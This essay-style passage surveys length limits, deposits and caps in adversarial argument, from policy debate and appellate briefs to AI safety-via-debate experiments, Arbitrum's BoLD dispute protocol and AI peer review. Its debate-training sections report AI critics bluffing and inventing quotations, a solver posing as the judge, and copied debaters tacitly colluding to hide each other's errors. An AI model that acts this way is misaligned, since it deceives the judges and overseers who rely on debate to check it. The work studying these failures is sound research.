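Under these rules, debaters gain an advantage by talking fast. If one team makes ten arguments and the other has time to answer only eight, the two unanswered arguments count as true, so the other team must speed up too. The order of the speeches adds to the pressure, because at one point the team opposing the change gives two speeches in a row, 13 minutes in total, and one opponent then has five minutes to answer them. If each answer takes as many words as the argument, that debater must speak 2.6 times as fast. Many policy debaters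 now exceed 300 words a minute, about twice the speed of conversation. They call this "spreading", from "speed" and "reading".

A round has 52 minutes of speeches, or 7,800 words at 150 words a minute and 15,600 at 300. The time limit fixed how long the judge had to listen, but debaters could still double the number of words the judge had to take in by speaking twice as fast.

Coaches set up other formats partly to escape fast speaking. The Cross Examination Debate Association began in 1971 and turned to broader questions of value, but its debaters sped up as well, and since 1996 it has shared its topic with the older policy circuit. Public Forum, which American high schools adopted in 2002, uses many judges from outside debating. Someone who can't follow 300 words a minute is unlikely to vote for a debater who speaks that fast. When former debaters judge, debaters tend to speed up again.

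AI debaters usually have a word limit instead of a time limit, so they can't make more arguments by talking faster, but they can still pack more claims into each sentence.

### Word limits in court

Courts limit both words and time. The US federal courts of appeals allow 13,000 words for each side's main brief, down from 14,000 before December 2016, and the Supreme Court normally gives each side half an hour to speak. In some long trials, the judge gives each side a fixed number of hours and keeps a running clock. Time spent questioning the other side's witnesses counts against the side asking the questions, so a long attack on a minor witness leaves less time for the rest of the case.

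In a 2015 study of civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, the legal scholars Gregory Sisk and Michael Heise found that appellants (the people challenging a decision) who filed longer briefs won more often. They were testing the view, held by many judges, that shorter briefs do better.

That doesn't prove that the extra pages won the cases. Sisk and Heise suggest that an appeal with good grounds for reversal may be more complicated and need more explaining. If so, a tighter limit would hurt appellants most, because they have to explain what went wrong, while the other side can rely on the existing decision. The debater who had to show that all five parts of a bridge were sound had the same problem.

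### Pixels and short stories

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei ran the first AI debate experiment, which Quanta Magazine describes. They gave two AI systems a picture of a handwritten digit. The systems defended different answers, such as 5 and 6, by taking turns revealing pixels to a weaker AI judge, without using any words. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Going from six pixels to four lowered the judge's accuracy by 11 percentage points when the pixels were random, but by less than four when the debaters chose them. This is one of the few experiments that tried two limits on the same task.

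Most later experiments were in text, and several used the same task. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, then argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge sees their arguments and the passages they quote.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested short debates in 2022. Their debaters had one turn each, and in a follow-up experiment they also had one turn to reply. Neither version made human judges significantly more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that the short format was partly to blame, because a debater who faces at most one reply has less reason to avoid lying. But Parrish's judges could also look at the story for 90 seconds and may have learned more from that than from the debaters, so the experiments can't establish that the debates were too short.

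For that 2023 experiment, Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University recruited mostly members of the university's debate team. The judges couldn't see the story but could ask questions. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, or about 130 words, and up to a third of that could be quotations. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", where the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per turn, so the judge got the same amount of text per round in both formats.

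In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI systems and fixed the length at three rounds. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and limited turns to 100 words to keep the human judges attentive.

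| Experiment | Judges | Limit for each debater | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 750 characters a turn; the judge decides when to stop | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Three turns of up to 150 words | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | Three turns of up to 150 words | 76% | 54% |
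| Carro and colleagues | People | Three turns of about 100 words | 58% | 49% |

The 58% in the last row is an improvement, because only 41% of the judges who read a debate had picked the right answer beforehand. Carro and colleagues had made sure that about half of their judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges in the consultancy group started at 51% and didn't improve.

We can't tell from the results in the table how the limit affected the judges' performance, because each experiment compared debate with consultancy under a single limit. The judges might have done better or worse with twice as many words.

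The story task also suits short debates unusually well, because one quotation can settle a question. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise the results by saying that debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these problems. They point out that debate's advantage on the story task also shrinks when judges can read the passage, so part of the advantage comes from debaters finding the evidence rather than from better checking.

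### Why obfuscated arguments hardly appeared

Michael and his colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, although Barnes and Christiano had built one for every physics question they studied. Barnes and Christiano used small numbers of tricky questions to find out what the best dishonest debater could do, and had their debaters break arguments into many sub-claims. Michael's group instead wanted to know whether debate helped a judge in a fairly natural conversation.

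The story task also makes it hard to hide a flaw, because both debaters have the full text. If one claims that the captain never left the ship, the other can search the 5,000 words for the scene where he did and quote it. The judge knows the quotation is genuine, so he or she doesn't have to check a long chain of reasoning. In the physics debates, neither side could end the argument by quoting from a trusted text.

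The length limit may have helped too, though nobody tested this. An argument with 30 claims doesn't fit into 130 words, but a patient debater could have built one up over several turns. The human debaters may also not have been good enough at deception. The researchers acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a strong dishonest strategy, and suggest looking for one by training AI debaters much harder.

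Debaters who can quote still struggle with some questions. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates where human judges had chosen the wrong answer. In 26% of them, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it depended on a large inference or a guess beyond the text. The New York researchers expect more trouble with knowledge that comes from a great many examples, such as an expert's intuition, because no short passage contains it.

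### Judges who stop too soon

Judges who decide when to end a debate sometimes end it too early. In the New York experiment, human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. In a quarter of the debates that the judge got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In another 8%, the judge had switched sides and immediately ended the debate.

Judges lost 0.05 points for each extra round, which gave them a reason to hurry. Before that penalty, their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had given the right answer. For a judge who already gave the right answer 90%, another round would improve the score only if it raised that probability to more than about 93%. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round after the first round or after a judge changes their mind.

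That rule would be easy to try, but there is little evidence for it. The judges got only about 25 human debates wrong, so early stops account for about eight errors. The researchers also identified these cases by sorting the errors afterwards, and some of those judges might have kept the wrong answer after another round.

### Do more rounds help?

Khan and colleagues ran the story debates for up to six rounds and found that AI judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge, stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got significantly worse after the second round. The researchers think further rounds helped the dishonest side more because the honest debaters often missed the best quotations. They still used three rounds in their main experiments, because a debater needs the second to criticise the opponent and the third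 to answer criticism.

Elasky and colleagues got a similar result with newer AI systems. One system proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairings of debaters and judges they tried, debate made the judge clearly better than consultancy did at telling right answers from wrong ones. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in those three, and the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of the answers.

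In the other two pairings, debate didn't help, with or without rebuttals. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges checked answers themselves less often when a critic was involved. When one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, reached a correct verdict in a consultancy, it had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic in the transcript, that fell to between 16% and 31%. The judge instead mostly summarised what the debaters had said, so more rounds would only have given it more text to summarise.

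A second round of debate can make a judge's scores less accurate. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system that grades essays by having one AI argue for an essay's strengths and another point out its weaknesses before a judge gives the score. Adding a second exchange sharply reduced agreement with the reference scores on both sets of essays tested. The paper suggests that longer debates drift off topic and contradict themselves, though the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

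Extra rounds have helped judges that could do little reasoning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained an AI system to solve mathematics problems. A critic argued that each solution was wrong, and a weaker AI judge decided who had won. Letting the solver reply with a rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge. The researchers then stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its verdict to under fifty words. The critic began to bluff constantly and make up quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed it. With a rebuttal, the solver trained under this weakened judge became nearly as accurate as one trained under the standard judge without a rebuttal.

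The research group Arcadia Alignment found something similar in 2026. It had an AI system write many solutions to each problem and then selected the one that the judge rated highest, which imitates how training rewards whatever persuades the judge. The judge had to give its verdict without any reasoning. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions made the selected one less likely to be right, because the selection favoured solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped with visual puzzles but did harm with formal mathematical proofs.

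More rounds also mean more text, so the group checked whether the extra text alone explained the gains. It gave the solver as much extra thinking as a critique and a rebuttal would have taken up. Debate still did better on programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on proofs. The main test covered only 28 questions, so the differences between types of problem may not replicate.

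These results suggest that an AI judge that can work through a problem itself needs little more than one good criticism, while one that can't also needs the other side's reply, because it has no other way to tell a real objection from a bluff. Most of this evidence comes from AI judges, which don't get tired or bored as human judges do.

### Longer arguments win

Khan and colleagues became suspicious of length when one of their methods for improving arguments also made the arguments much longer. They held a tournament between two AI systems that wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The longer versions won more often. They concluded that the judge preferred longer arguments even when those arguments were worse, and limited each turn to 150 words in their main experiments.

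This test did isolate length, but it measured who won, not whether the judge was right. If both debaters write 300 words, neither has an advantage in length, but the judge's accuracy may not change. The result is therefore a good reason to give both sides the same limit, but it doesn't show that the limit should be low.

AI judges differ in whether they favour longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested them on pairs of answers, one original and one expanded. Three of the judges, including a Llama model, favoured the expanded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All four nearly always preferred a complete answer to one with the end cut off, so they could recognise when length was useful.

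An AI judge can also find long arguments harder to assess, whether or not it is biased towards them. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had AI systems rank the arguments in online debates and compared their rankings with one from a formal theory of argument. With plain instructions, the systems did best on the shortest quarter of the arguments and worse on longer ones, with a slight recovery on the longest. Giving them worked examples, or asking them to reason step by step, largely removed the difference. A better prompt can therefore provide some of the benefit of a word limit without cutting anything from the debate.

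People may have the same preference, but the evidence is weaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University wrote detective-story debates in which one side gave an extra reason for its accusation. This moved human verdicts towards that side by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 22. At most 80 of the study's 369 judges saw these debates. The researchers also kept only debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary debates. Judges swayed by the longer side weren't necessarily falling for padding, since that side did give one more reason.

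Training makes the problem much worse, because an AI system rewarded for winning will learn to exploit any preference the judge has. When the Google DeepMind researchers trained their critic without a word limit in early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess, kept the contest balanced. This is the strongest evidence that a length limit can protect a judge. The solver could still write as much as it needed to explain its solution.

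When the researchers pooled their runs, accuracy peaked at about 74.7% with debate training, 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, and about 77.3% when the system learned from the correct answers. Debate's larger benefit was keeping accuracy near its peak. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments as if they came from the judge, and its accuracy fell as training went on.

The critic was still dishonest under the limit. It learned to complain about ambiguities in the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. At 150 words it became more aggressive, used bold text, and occasionally dominated the debates again, although the solver's accuracy held steady. The researchers also see the limit as a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, and the critic then has to leave out part of the explanation even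 when it would have helped the judge. They hope to replace the limit with something less restrictive, or with judges who are less easily impressed by length.

### Where to spend the judge's time

Debates in Khan and colleagues' format have at most 900 words, which take about four minutes to read, while the story takes about 20. Their human judges spent over a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or more than nine minutes each, so they were clearly doing more than reading. In the New York experiment, debaters quoted only 3.5% of the story on average, and debates were about a third shorter than consultancies.

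If a question deserves more time, combining several judges' answers may be a better use of it than a longer debate. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions after each round of a debate did not change their accuracy. Combining six human judges' answers, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. That takes the six judges nearly an hour in total, and one person could have read the whole story in less than half that time, so the method would save time only with much longer sources.

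Carro and colleagues also found that votes worked better than discussion. When they combined the votes of people who had read the same debate, the groups' accuracy was 43% before reading and 63% afterwards. Discussing the debate for three to ten minutes added nothing to the gain from reading it. With AI judges, going from three votes to seven made no significant difference. Those judges were all copies of the same model, so they probably shared many of the same blind spots, even though the researchers had given them different starting beliefs.

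## Can caps and deposits bind arguers that can be copied?

A cap limits copied arguers only if someone controls the number of copies, as a developer does in a training run. In an open forum, one operator can appear under a thousand names, so a cap on each name limits very little. Deposits work better there because each claim needs its own deposit, whoever makes it. But a deposit deters a false claim only if someone can refute the claim, and a large deposit also deters honest arguers who are unsure.

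### Who controls the number of arguers

In debate training, the developer sets the number of debaters, the number of turns each gets and the maximum length of a turn. When the Google DeepMind researchers limited their critic to 150 words, it could not use a second account to get around the limit.

Copies can still help a debater prepare. According to The Next Web, OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of agent time, to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A debater could put as much work into a single 150-word turn, but the judge would still read only 150 words. The developer could keep the debate fair by giving both sides the same amount of computing.

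A conference has much less control, because it can identify authors only through their accounts. To enforce a cap, it must be able to tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

The 2027 *Call for Papers* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, allows 12 submissions per author, but only three for anyone who has never had a paper accepted at AISTATS, ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. An invented author starts without a record, so an operator would need 334 of them to submit 1,000 papers, compared with 84 if the higher cap applied to everyone. Authors must keep their profiles up to date, and the conference can desk-reject papers if a profile is wrong. It also refuses to add or remove authors after the abstract deadline. A record of accepted papers is hard to forge in bulk because it takes years to build, but this means the lower cap also applies to real newcomers.

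### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it published something on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of OpenAI's chatbot, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). If two referees each spent 20 hours on every manuscript, the reviews would take 28,880 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work.

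OpenAI put the manuscripts in its own public repository, so no venue's cap applied. If it had sent all 722 to one conference with ICLR's cap of 20 per author, a single author could have submitted only 20 of them. With 37 authors, all 722 could have gone to reviewers, and OpenAI has far more than 37 researchers. Even AISTATS's limit of three for newcomers would have required only 241 names. The cap would have limited an individual working alone with the same model, but hardly affected a company.

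The cap would also have kept out correct solutions as readily as mistaken ones, and would not have helped anyone find the mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee who received only one of those two might have found nothing wrong in it.

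### Proofs that a computer can check

The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs in computer-checkable code. In Lean, the author writes out the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If a sign error breaks the argument, the proof fails the check. If the proof passes, a reader has to check only that the definitions and the theorem match the result claimed in the paper.

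A venue could require such a proof for entry. About 325 of OpenAI's manuscripts would have met that requirement. If each manuscript has two referees, and each referee needs 20 hours for a full reading but only two to check a theorem's wording, those 325 would take 1,300 hours instead of 13,000. The other 400 or so would have to wait until somebody formalised them. These are also riskier, since OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

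The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track complained that authors who submit AI-generated text leave reviewers with the work of verifying it. Requiring a formal proof that a program can check returns that work to the author. It also makes identity irrelevant, because the program rejects an invalid proof whoever submits it, and rejecting a thousand copies takes little computing time. An obfuscated argument can't get through either, because the program checks every step, however long the proof is.

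Even in mathematics, an AI system can produce thousands of true but pointless theorems, and someone still has to decide which are worth reading. A valid proof can also rest on a flawed definition. If an author defines a "safe" bridge as one that can carry its own weight, Lean will accept a proof that the bridge is safe even if it can't carry traffic. Outside mathematics and software, people can rarely write an argument in a form Lean can check.

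### Computational postage

In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each email. The recipient would accept the message only if the solution was right, and wouldn't need to know who the sender was. An ordinary sender would need a few seconds of computing time for one message, but a spammer with a million messages would run out of machine time.

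In Hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's machine combines a number with the recipient's address and the date, then scrambles the combination. The result must begin with a set number of zeros, and the machine can find a number that works only by trial and error. Twenty binary zeros take about a million attempts, and each extra zero doubles the work. The recipient checks the answer with a single calculation. Because the puzzle includes the address and date, a spammer can't use one solution twice.

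Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to deter spam. A spammer's machine cost about a dollar a day to run. Spammers charged around 0.005 cents per email at the time, but had once charged 0.1 cents and could plausibly do so again. They could also use machines they had taken over with viruses.

| What the puzzle has to achieve | Most emails a spammer's machine may send per day | Time per puzzle |
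|---|---|---|
| Cover the running costs at 0.005 cents an email | 20,000 | 4.3 seconds |
| Make spam unprofitable at 0.1 cents an email, allowing for the spammer's wages | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Cut spam to 1% of legitimate email when spammers use a million stolen machines | 250 | 346 seconds |

The average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so the strictest limit was only about four times normal use. Laurie and Clayton checked a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that about 1.6% had sent more than four times the average. Many people also switch on their computers just before sending their messages, and an hourly limit would have obstructed 13% of legitimate users. They concluded that the scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest senders and spammers can do. Excusing trusted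 senders from the puzzles would help, but the recipient would have to know who they are, and Laurie and Clayton expected such mixed schemes to be complex and fragile.

A conference that required a computational puzzle with each submission would have the same problem. If renting the equivalent of a laptop costs ten cents an hour, a puzzle that keeps a student's laptop busy for a week would cost a commercial operator $16.80 per paper, far less than IJCAI's $100 fee. A fee can also pay reviewers, whereas solving a puzzle benefits no one.

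Entry conditions that require intellectual work, such as a long checklist or written answers about the paper, have a different weakness, which is that AI can meet them for less money each year. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a checklist that takes $20 of AI work today would cost about $1.54 in a year and 12 cents in two. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of answering a question at a level that scores 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

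The cost of solving a Hashcash puzzle falls only as fast as the cost of ordinary computing, because better AI doesn't make the puzzle easier. A money deposit doesn't get cheaper as computers improve.

### How a blockchain settles a dispute

Blockchains have had to make deposits work where anyone can join under any number of names. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for users of Ethereum, a larger blockchain, and reports the results to Ethereum. Like a judge with limited attention, Ethereum can't repeat all of that work. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) presents the protocol that now resolves disagreements about the results. The protocol went live on 12 February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

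The documentation from Arbitrum gives the sums and deadlines. A dispute works like this:

1. A proposer posts a claim about the result of a batch of transactions and puts up 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $9 million at the late-2024 price in Arbitrum's calculations.
2. Anyone who disagrees has seven days to post a rival claim with a deposit of its own. Each side also commits to the complete list of intermediate results by publishing a short fingerprint of the list, which would change if anyone altered a single entry.
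3. Each side splits its list in half. If they agree about the first half, the disagreement must start in the second. They then split the disputed half again.
4. The longest possible dispute covers 2⁶⁹ steps, or about 590 quintillion, and 69 halvings reduce that to one. To argue at the two finer levels of detail, a party must add deposits of 555 and 79 ETH.
5. Ethereum checks the one remaining step itself.
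6. The claim that has gone unanswered for long enough wins. Its supporters get their deposits back and the other side loses its own.

This is close to the cross-examination protocol for AI debate, but with money at stake. The judge's final check is easy because each step is a single computer instruction with one right answer.

Answering a false claim costs much less than the main deposit of 3,600 ETH, most of which is meant to deter delay. For a simpler version of the protocol with 26 halvings, *Fraud Proof Protocols* puts the transaction fees for one challenge at about 1.3 ETH.

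### Delay by many challengers

A false claim on Arbitrum can do damage even if it is certain to lose, because users can't withdraw their money until the dispute ends. The earlier protocol let each party take part in only one challenge at a time, and Alvarez and colleagues describe how a group could exploit this. One member backs a false claim while the others pretend to back the true one. The first member fights each of the others before facing an honest opponent, and the others lose on purpose, as slowly as they can. With *N* attackers the delay is roughly 2*N* challenge periods, so if a period lasts a week, ten attackers can delay withdrawals by about 20 weeks. Arbitrum had to restrict participation to a list of known parties, so in effect it relied on identity.

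BoLD gets rid of the list by attaching each dispute to a claim instead of a person. A correct list of results has only one correct first half and one correct second half, so everyone who defends the true claim makes the same moves. If one defender goes offline, a stranger can take over. Confederates who pretend to support the true claim can't lose on its behalf, because anyone else can make the right move. The protocol finishes within two challenge periods, however many attackers there are.

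That speed has a drawback compared with a tournament between claims, in which half of the claims drop out in each round. Cartesi, another blockchain project, designed such a tournament. The table compares the simplest version of each design, assuming a one-week challenge period.

| Design | Longest delay with eight attackers | How the honest side's costs grow |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Arbitrum protocol | about 16 weeks | With the number of attackers |
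| Cartesi's tournament | 5 weeks | With the logarithm of the number of false claims |
| BoLD | 2 weeks | With the number of false claims |

BoLD's defenders must answer all the false claims at once. They will get their money back, but they need it up front, and an attacker might hope they run out. The deposits for the finer levels are the main worry, because an attacker who makes ten deposits at one level can force the honest side to make ten at the next. Each level's deposit therefore has to be several times larger than the next level's. In Arbitrum's figures, the deposits are 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH, so each is about 6.5 to 7 times the next. Overall, Arbitrum calculates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar the defence costs. Raising that ratio to 1,000 would require an opening deposit of a million ETH, about $2.56 billion, which would keep out honest proposers too.

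Arbitrum based the size of the main deposit on the harm from delay. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion that they might want to withdraw. If they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, one extra week would have cost them

$3.4 billion × 0.05 ÷ 52 ≈ $3.27 million

The 3,600 ETH deposit was worth nearly three times that. Strangers who want to defend the truth but can't afford the deposit alone can pool their money, since BoLD treats a claim the same no matter who makes it.

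*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) instead deals with the shortage of money by having an honest party take on only a few of its challengers at a time and use its winnings to fund the deposits for the next round. If the number of disputes doubles each round, the honest party can face 1,023 challengers in ten rounds (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) without raising more money of its own.

These methods would be hard to apply to arguments in words. BoLD can treat a thousand identical claims as one because they have the same fingerprint, but paraphrases of an objection would each have a different one. Somebody would have to read them to see that they make the same point, which would use up the attention the protocol is supposed to save.

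Disputes argued in words often don't end in a step that a computer can check, either. *Accord* (2026) describes a system for disputes such as whether a freelance programmer delivered what a client ordered. Jurors put up deposits and vote, and those on the winning side share a fee and part of what the losing jurors forfeit. Copying doesn't help a dishonest juror much, because outvoting the others takes most of the money staked, however many names it is spread across. But an attacker can also bribe jurors, so *Accord* recommends using the system only for disputes worth less than the least it would cost to buy the result. The system also pays jurors for agreeing with one another, much as the NSF's reviewing bonus did.

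### Penalties in debate training

A developer can build a deposit into debate training by subtracting points from a debater whenever the judge accepts a refutation of one of its claims. The developer can give those points to the opponent or discard them, and this choice affects the debaters' incentive to refute each other's claims.

Suppose each of two debaters has made one weak claim that the other could refute. The winner of the debate gains 1 point and the loser loses 1 point. If only one debater refutes the other's claim, that debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, which raises its score by 0.2 points on average. A debater whose claim is refuted also loses 0.4 points.

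| | Penalty paid to nobody | Penalty paid to the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Both refute | −0.4 each | 0 each |
| Only one refutes | +0.2 for the refuter, −0.6 for the other | +0.6 for the refuter, −0.6 for the other |
| Neither refutes | 0 each | 0 each |

If nobody receives the penalty, the debaters do better when both stay silent about each other's mistakes than when both expose them. Each could still gain 0.2 by breaking this truce, so it may not last. But the debaters in a training run are often copies of the same model, and a copy has unusually good reason to expect its opponent to behave as it does. If the penalty goes to the opponent, the points always add up to zero, so a truce gains the pair nothing, and a debater gains 0.6 by breaking it.

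If an open forum pays forfeited deposits to whoever refutes a claim, an operator with two accounts could make a false claim from one, refute it from the other and recover its own deposit. Arbitrum gives honest defenders only 1% of what attackers forfeit, although it also plans to refund their transaction fees. Arbitrum says a larger reward would make defenders waste resources racing to post each move first, but the low reward also limits how much attackers can recover by challenging themselves. A developer running a two-player debate has neither problem, because there is only one opponent and the developer chooses it.

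### The honest debater who is unsure

Penalties also change what an honest debater is willing to say. Suppose a claim that survives is worth 0.2 points and a refuted one costs *D*. By the deposit threshold from the section on fees, with no preparation cost, the debater should make the claim only if its chance of surviving is above

*D* / (0.2 + *D*)

| Penalty for a refuted claim | Lowest chance at which the claim is worth making |
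|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 1.8 | 90% |

A debater who thinks there is a 30% chance that a bridge has a cracked weld would not report it even at the lowest of these penalties, although anyone about to drive across would want to know about the risk.

The developer can fix this by letting debaters state how sure they are. Under one rule, a debater who gives a claim a probability *q* gains 2*q* − *q*² points if the claim survives and loses *q*² if it doesn't. A debater who honestly reports the 30% chance gains 0.51 points or loses 0.09, for an average gain of 0.09. Claiming to be certain would lose 0.4 points on average. Honest reporting always gives the highest average score under this rule. The opponent can receive the opposite score to keep the total at zero.

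However, every honestly reported claim now earns something on average, so a debater could submit hundreds of unlikely ones. The developer would also have to limit the number of claims, which is easy in a training run. In an open forum, enforcing that limit would again require verifying participants' identities.

Like a submission cost, a penalty can deter false arguments without deterring true ones only if the judge can tell them apart. Suppose a successful argument earns one point and a refuted one loses *D* points. Let *c* be the chance that a false argument is refuted and *e* the chance that a true one is. A false argument then loses points on average if *D* is above (1 − *c*)/*c*, and a true one gains points on average if *D* is below (1 − *e*)/*e*.

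With *c* at 50% and *e* at 1%, any penalty between 1 and 99 points would work. Obfuscated arguments are much harder to deter. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false and the opponent has to guess which, *c* is 0.1%, and lying is unprofitable only if the penalty is above 999 points. At that penalty, an honest debater whom the judge wrongly rules against 1% of the time would lose about nine points per argument on average, and would do better to say nothing. A larger penalty would only increase that loss, so the opponent has to get better at finding the flaw or the judge has to make fewer mistakes.

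### AI reviewers

If arguers can be copied, judges can be too. Reciprocal reviewing breaks down when papers arrive without a qualified reviewer, but a venue can run an AI reviewer on as many papers as it receives. The need for reviews is growing quickly. Jessica (2026) notes in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that TMLR used to take about 60 days to receive 500 submissions, and by June 2026 took 19.

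AAAI has run the largest trial of AI reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* reports that its system reviewed all 22,977 papers that went to full review for the 2026 conference in less than a day. At three hours a review, one person working full time would have needed about 34 years. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. The survey is encouraging, but a reader can find a review convincing without knowing which errors it missed.

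Two venues have since given AI reviewers a narrower job. In July 2026, TMLR began an experiment in which every submission gets one AI review that assesses only whether the work is sound. AISTATS has a similar trial for 2027. According to its *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, the AI looks for factual problems, such as gaps in proofs, unsupported claims and numbers in the text that don't match the tables. It doesn't judge whether the work is new or important, and people make all the decisions without a score or recommendation from the AI.

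Human reviewers write their reviews without seeing the AI's. The authors then get both and can reply, and the reviewers and area chairs discuss the AI's points only after that. *This is the Alignment journal development blog series* proposes the same order for a planned journal on AI alignment, so that the AI report doesn't influence a reviewer's first opinion.

So far, these reviews add to what people have to read. Every AISTATS paper still needs at least three human reviews, and the conference counts any of these as missing if it suspects that a language model wrote it. The AI review is therefore an extra document for the area chair to consider. Suppose an AI reviewer raised five possible errors in each of AAAI's 22,977 papers, and an area chair needed ten minutes to check each one. Checking the output of a single day would then take more than 19,000 hours, or nearly ten years of full-time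 work. The number of objections depends partly on the tool's settings. OpenAIReview's *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* reports that its tool made 68 comments in one mode and 247 in another, while a competing service made 52.

Somebody also has to check the AI reviewer. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes a final stage in which the system checks its own review for factual errors and unsupported statements. This can catch careless mistakes, but a model that gets a proof wrong once may get it wrong again. Authors are better at spotting false criticisms of their papers and have good reason to report them, but no reason to mention errors the AI missed. A venue will therefore learn much more from their replies about false criticisms than about missed errors.

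Authors can also use AI reviewers. OpenAIReview says that a good AI review now costs no more than a cup of coffee. Authors can use one to fix mistakes before submitting, which saves everyone time, but a dishonest author can also use one to find out which version of a flawed paper passes. If the reviewer catches the flaw 80% of the time, independently for each version, an author who tries ten versions has an 89% chance of finding at least one that passes. A venue can make this harder by keeping its own system private, unless the author's reviewer tends to miss similar flaws.

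AISTATS hides the AI's review from the human reviewers until they have written their own, which also allows a rough estimate of how many errors both have missed. Suppose the AI finds 60 real errors in a sample of papers and the human reviewers find 40, and 24 of these are the same. The AI has then found 24 of the 40 errors that people found, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the errors, there are about 100 in total, and since the two lists together contain 76, about 24 are still undiscovered. This calculation assumes that the errors people miss are no harder for the AI to find than the ones they catch. Some errors are probably hard for both, so the real number missed would be higher, and an obfuscated argument would be among the most likely to escape both.
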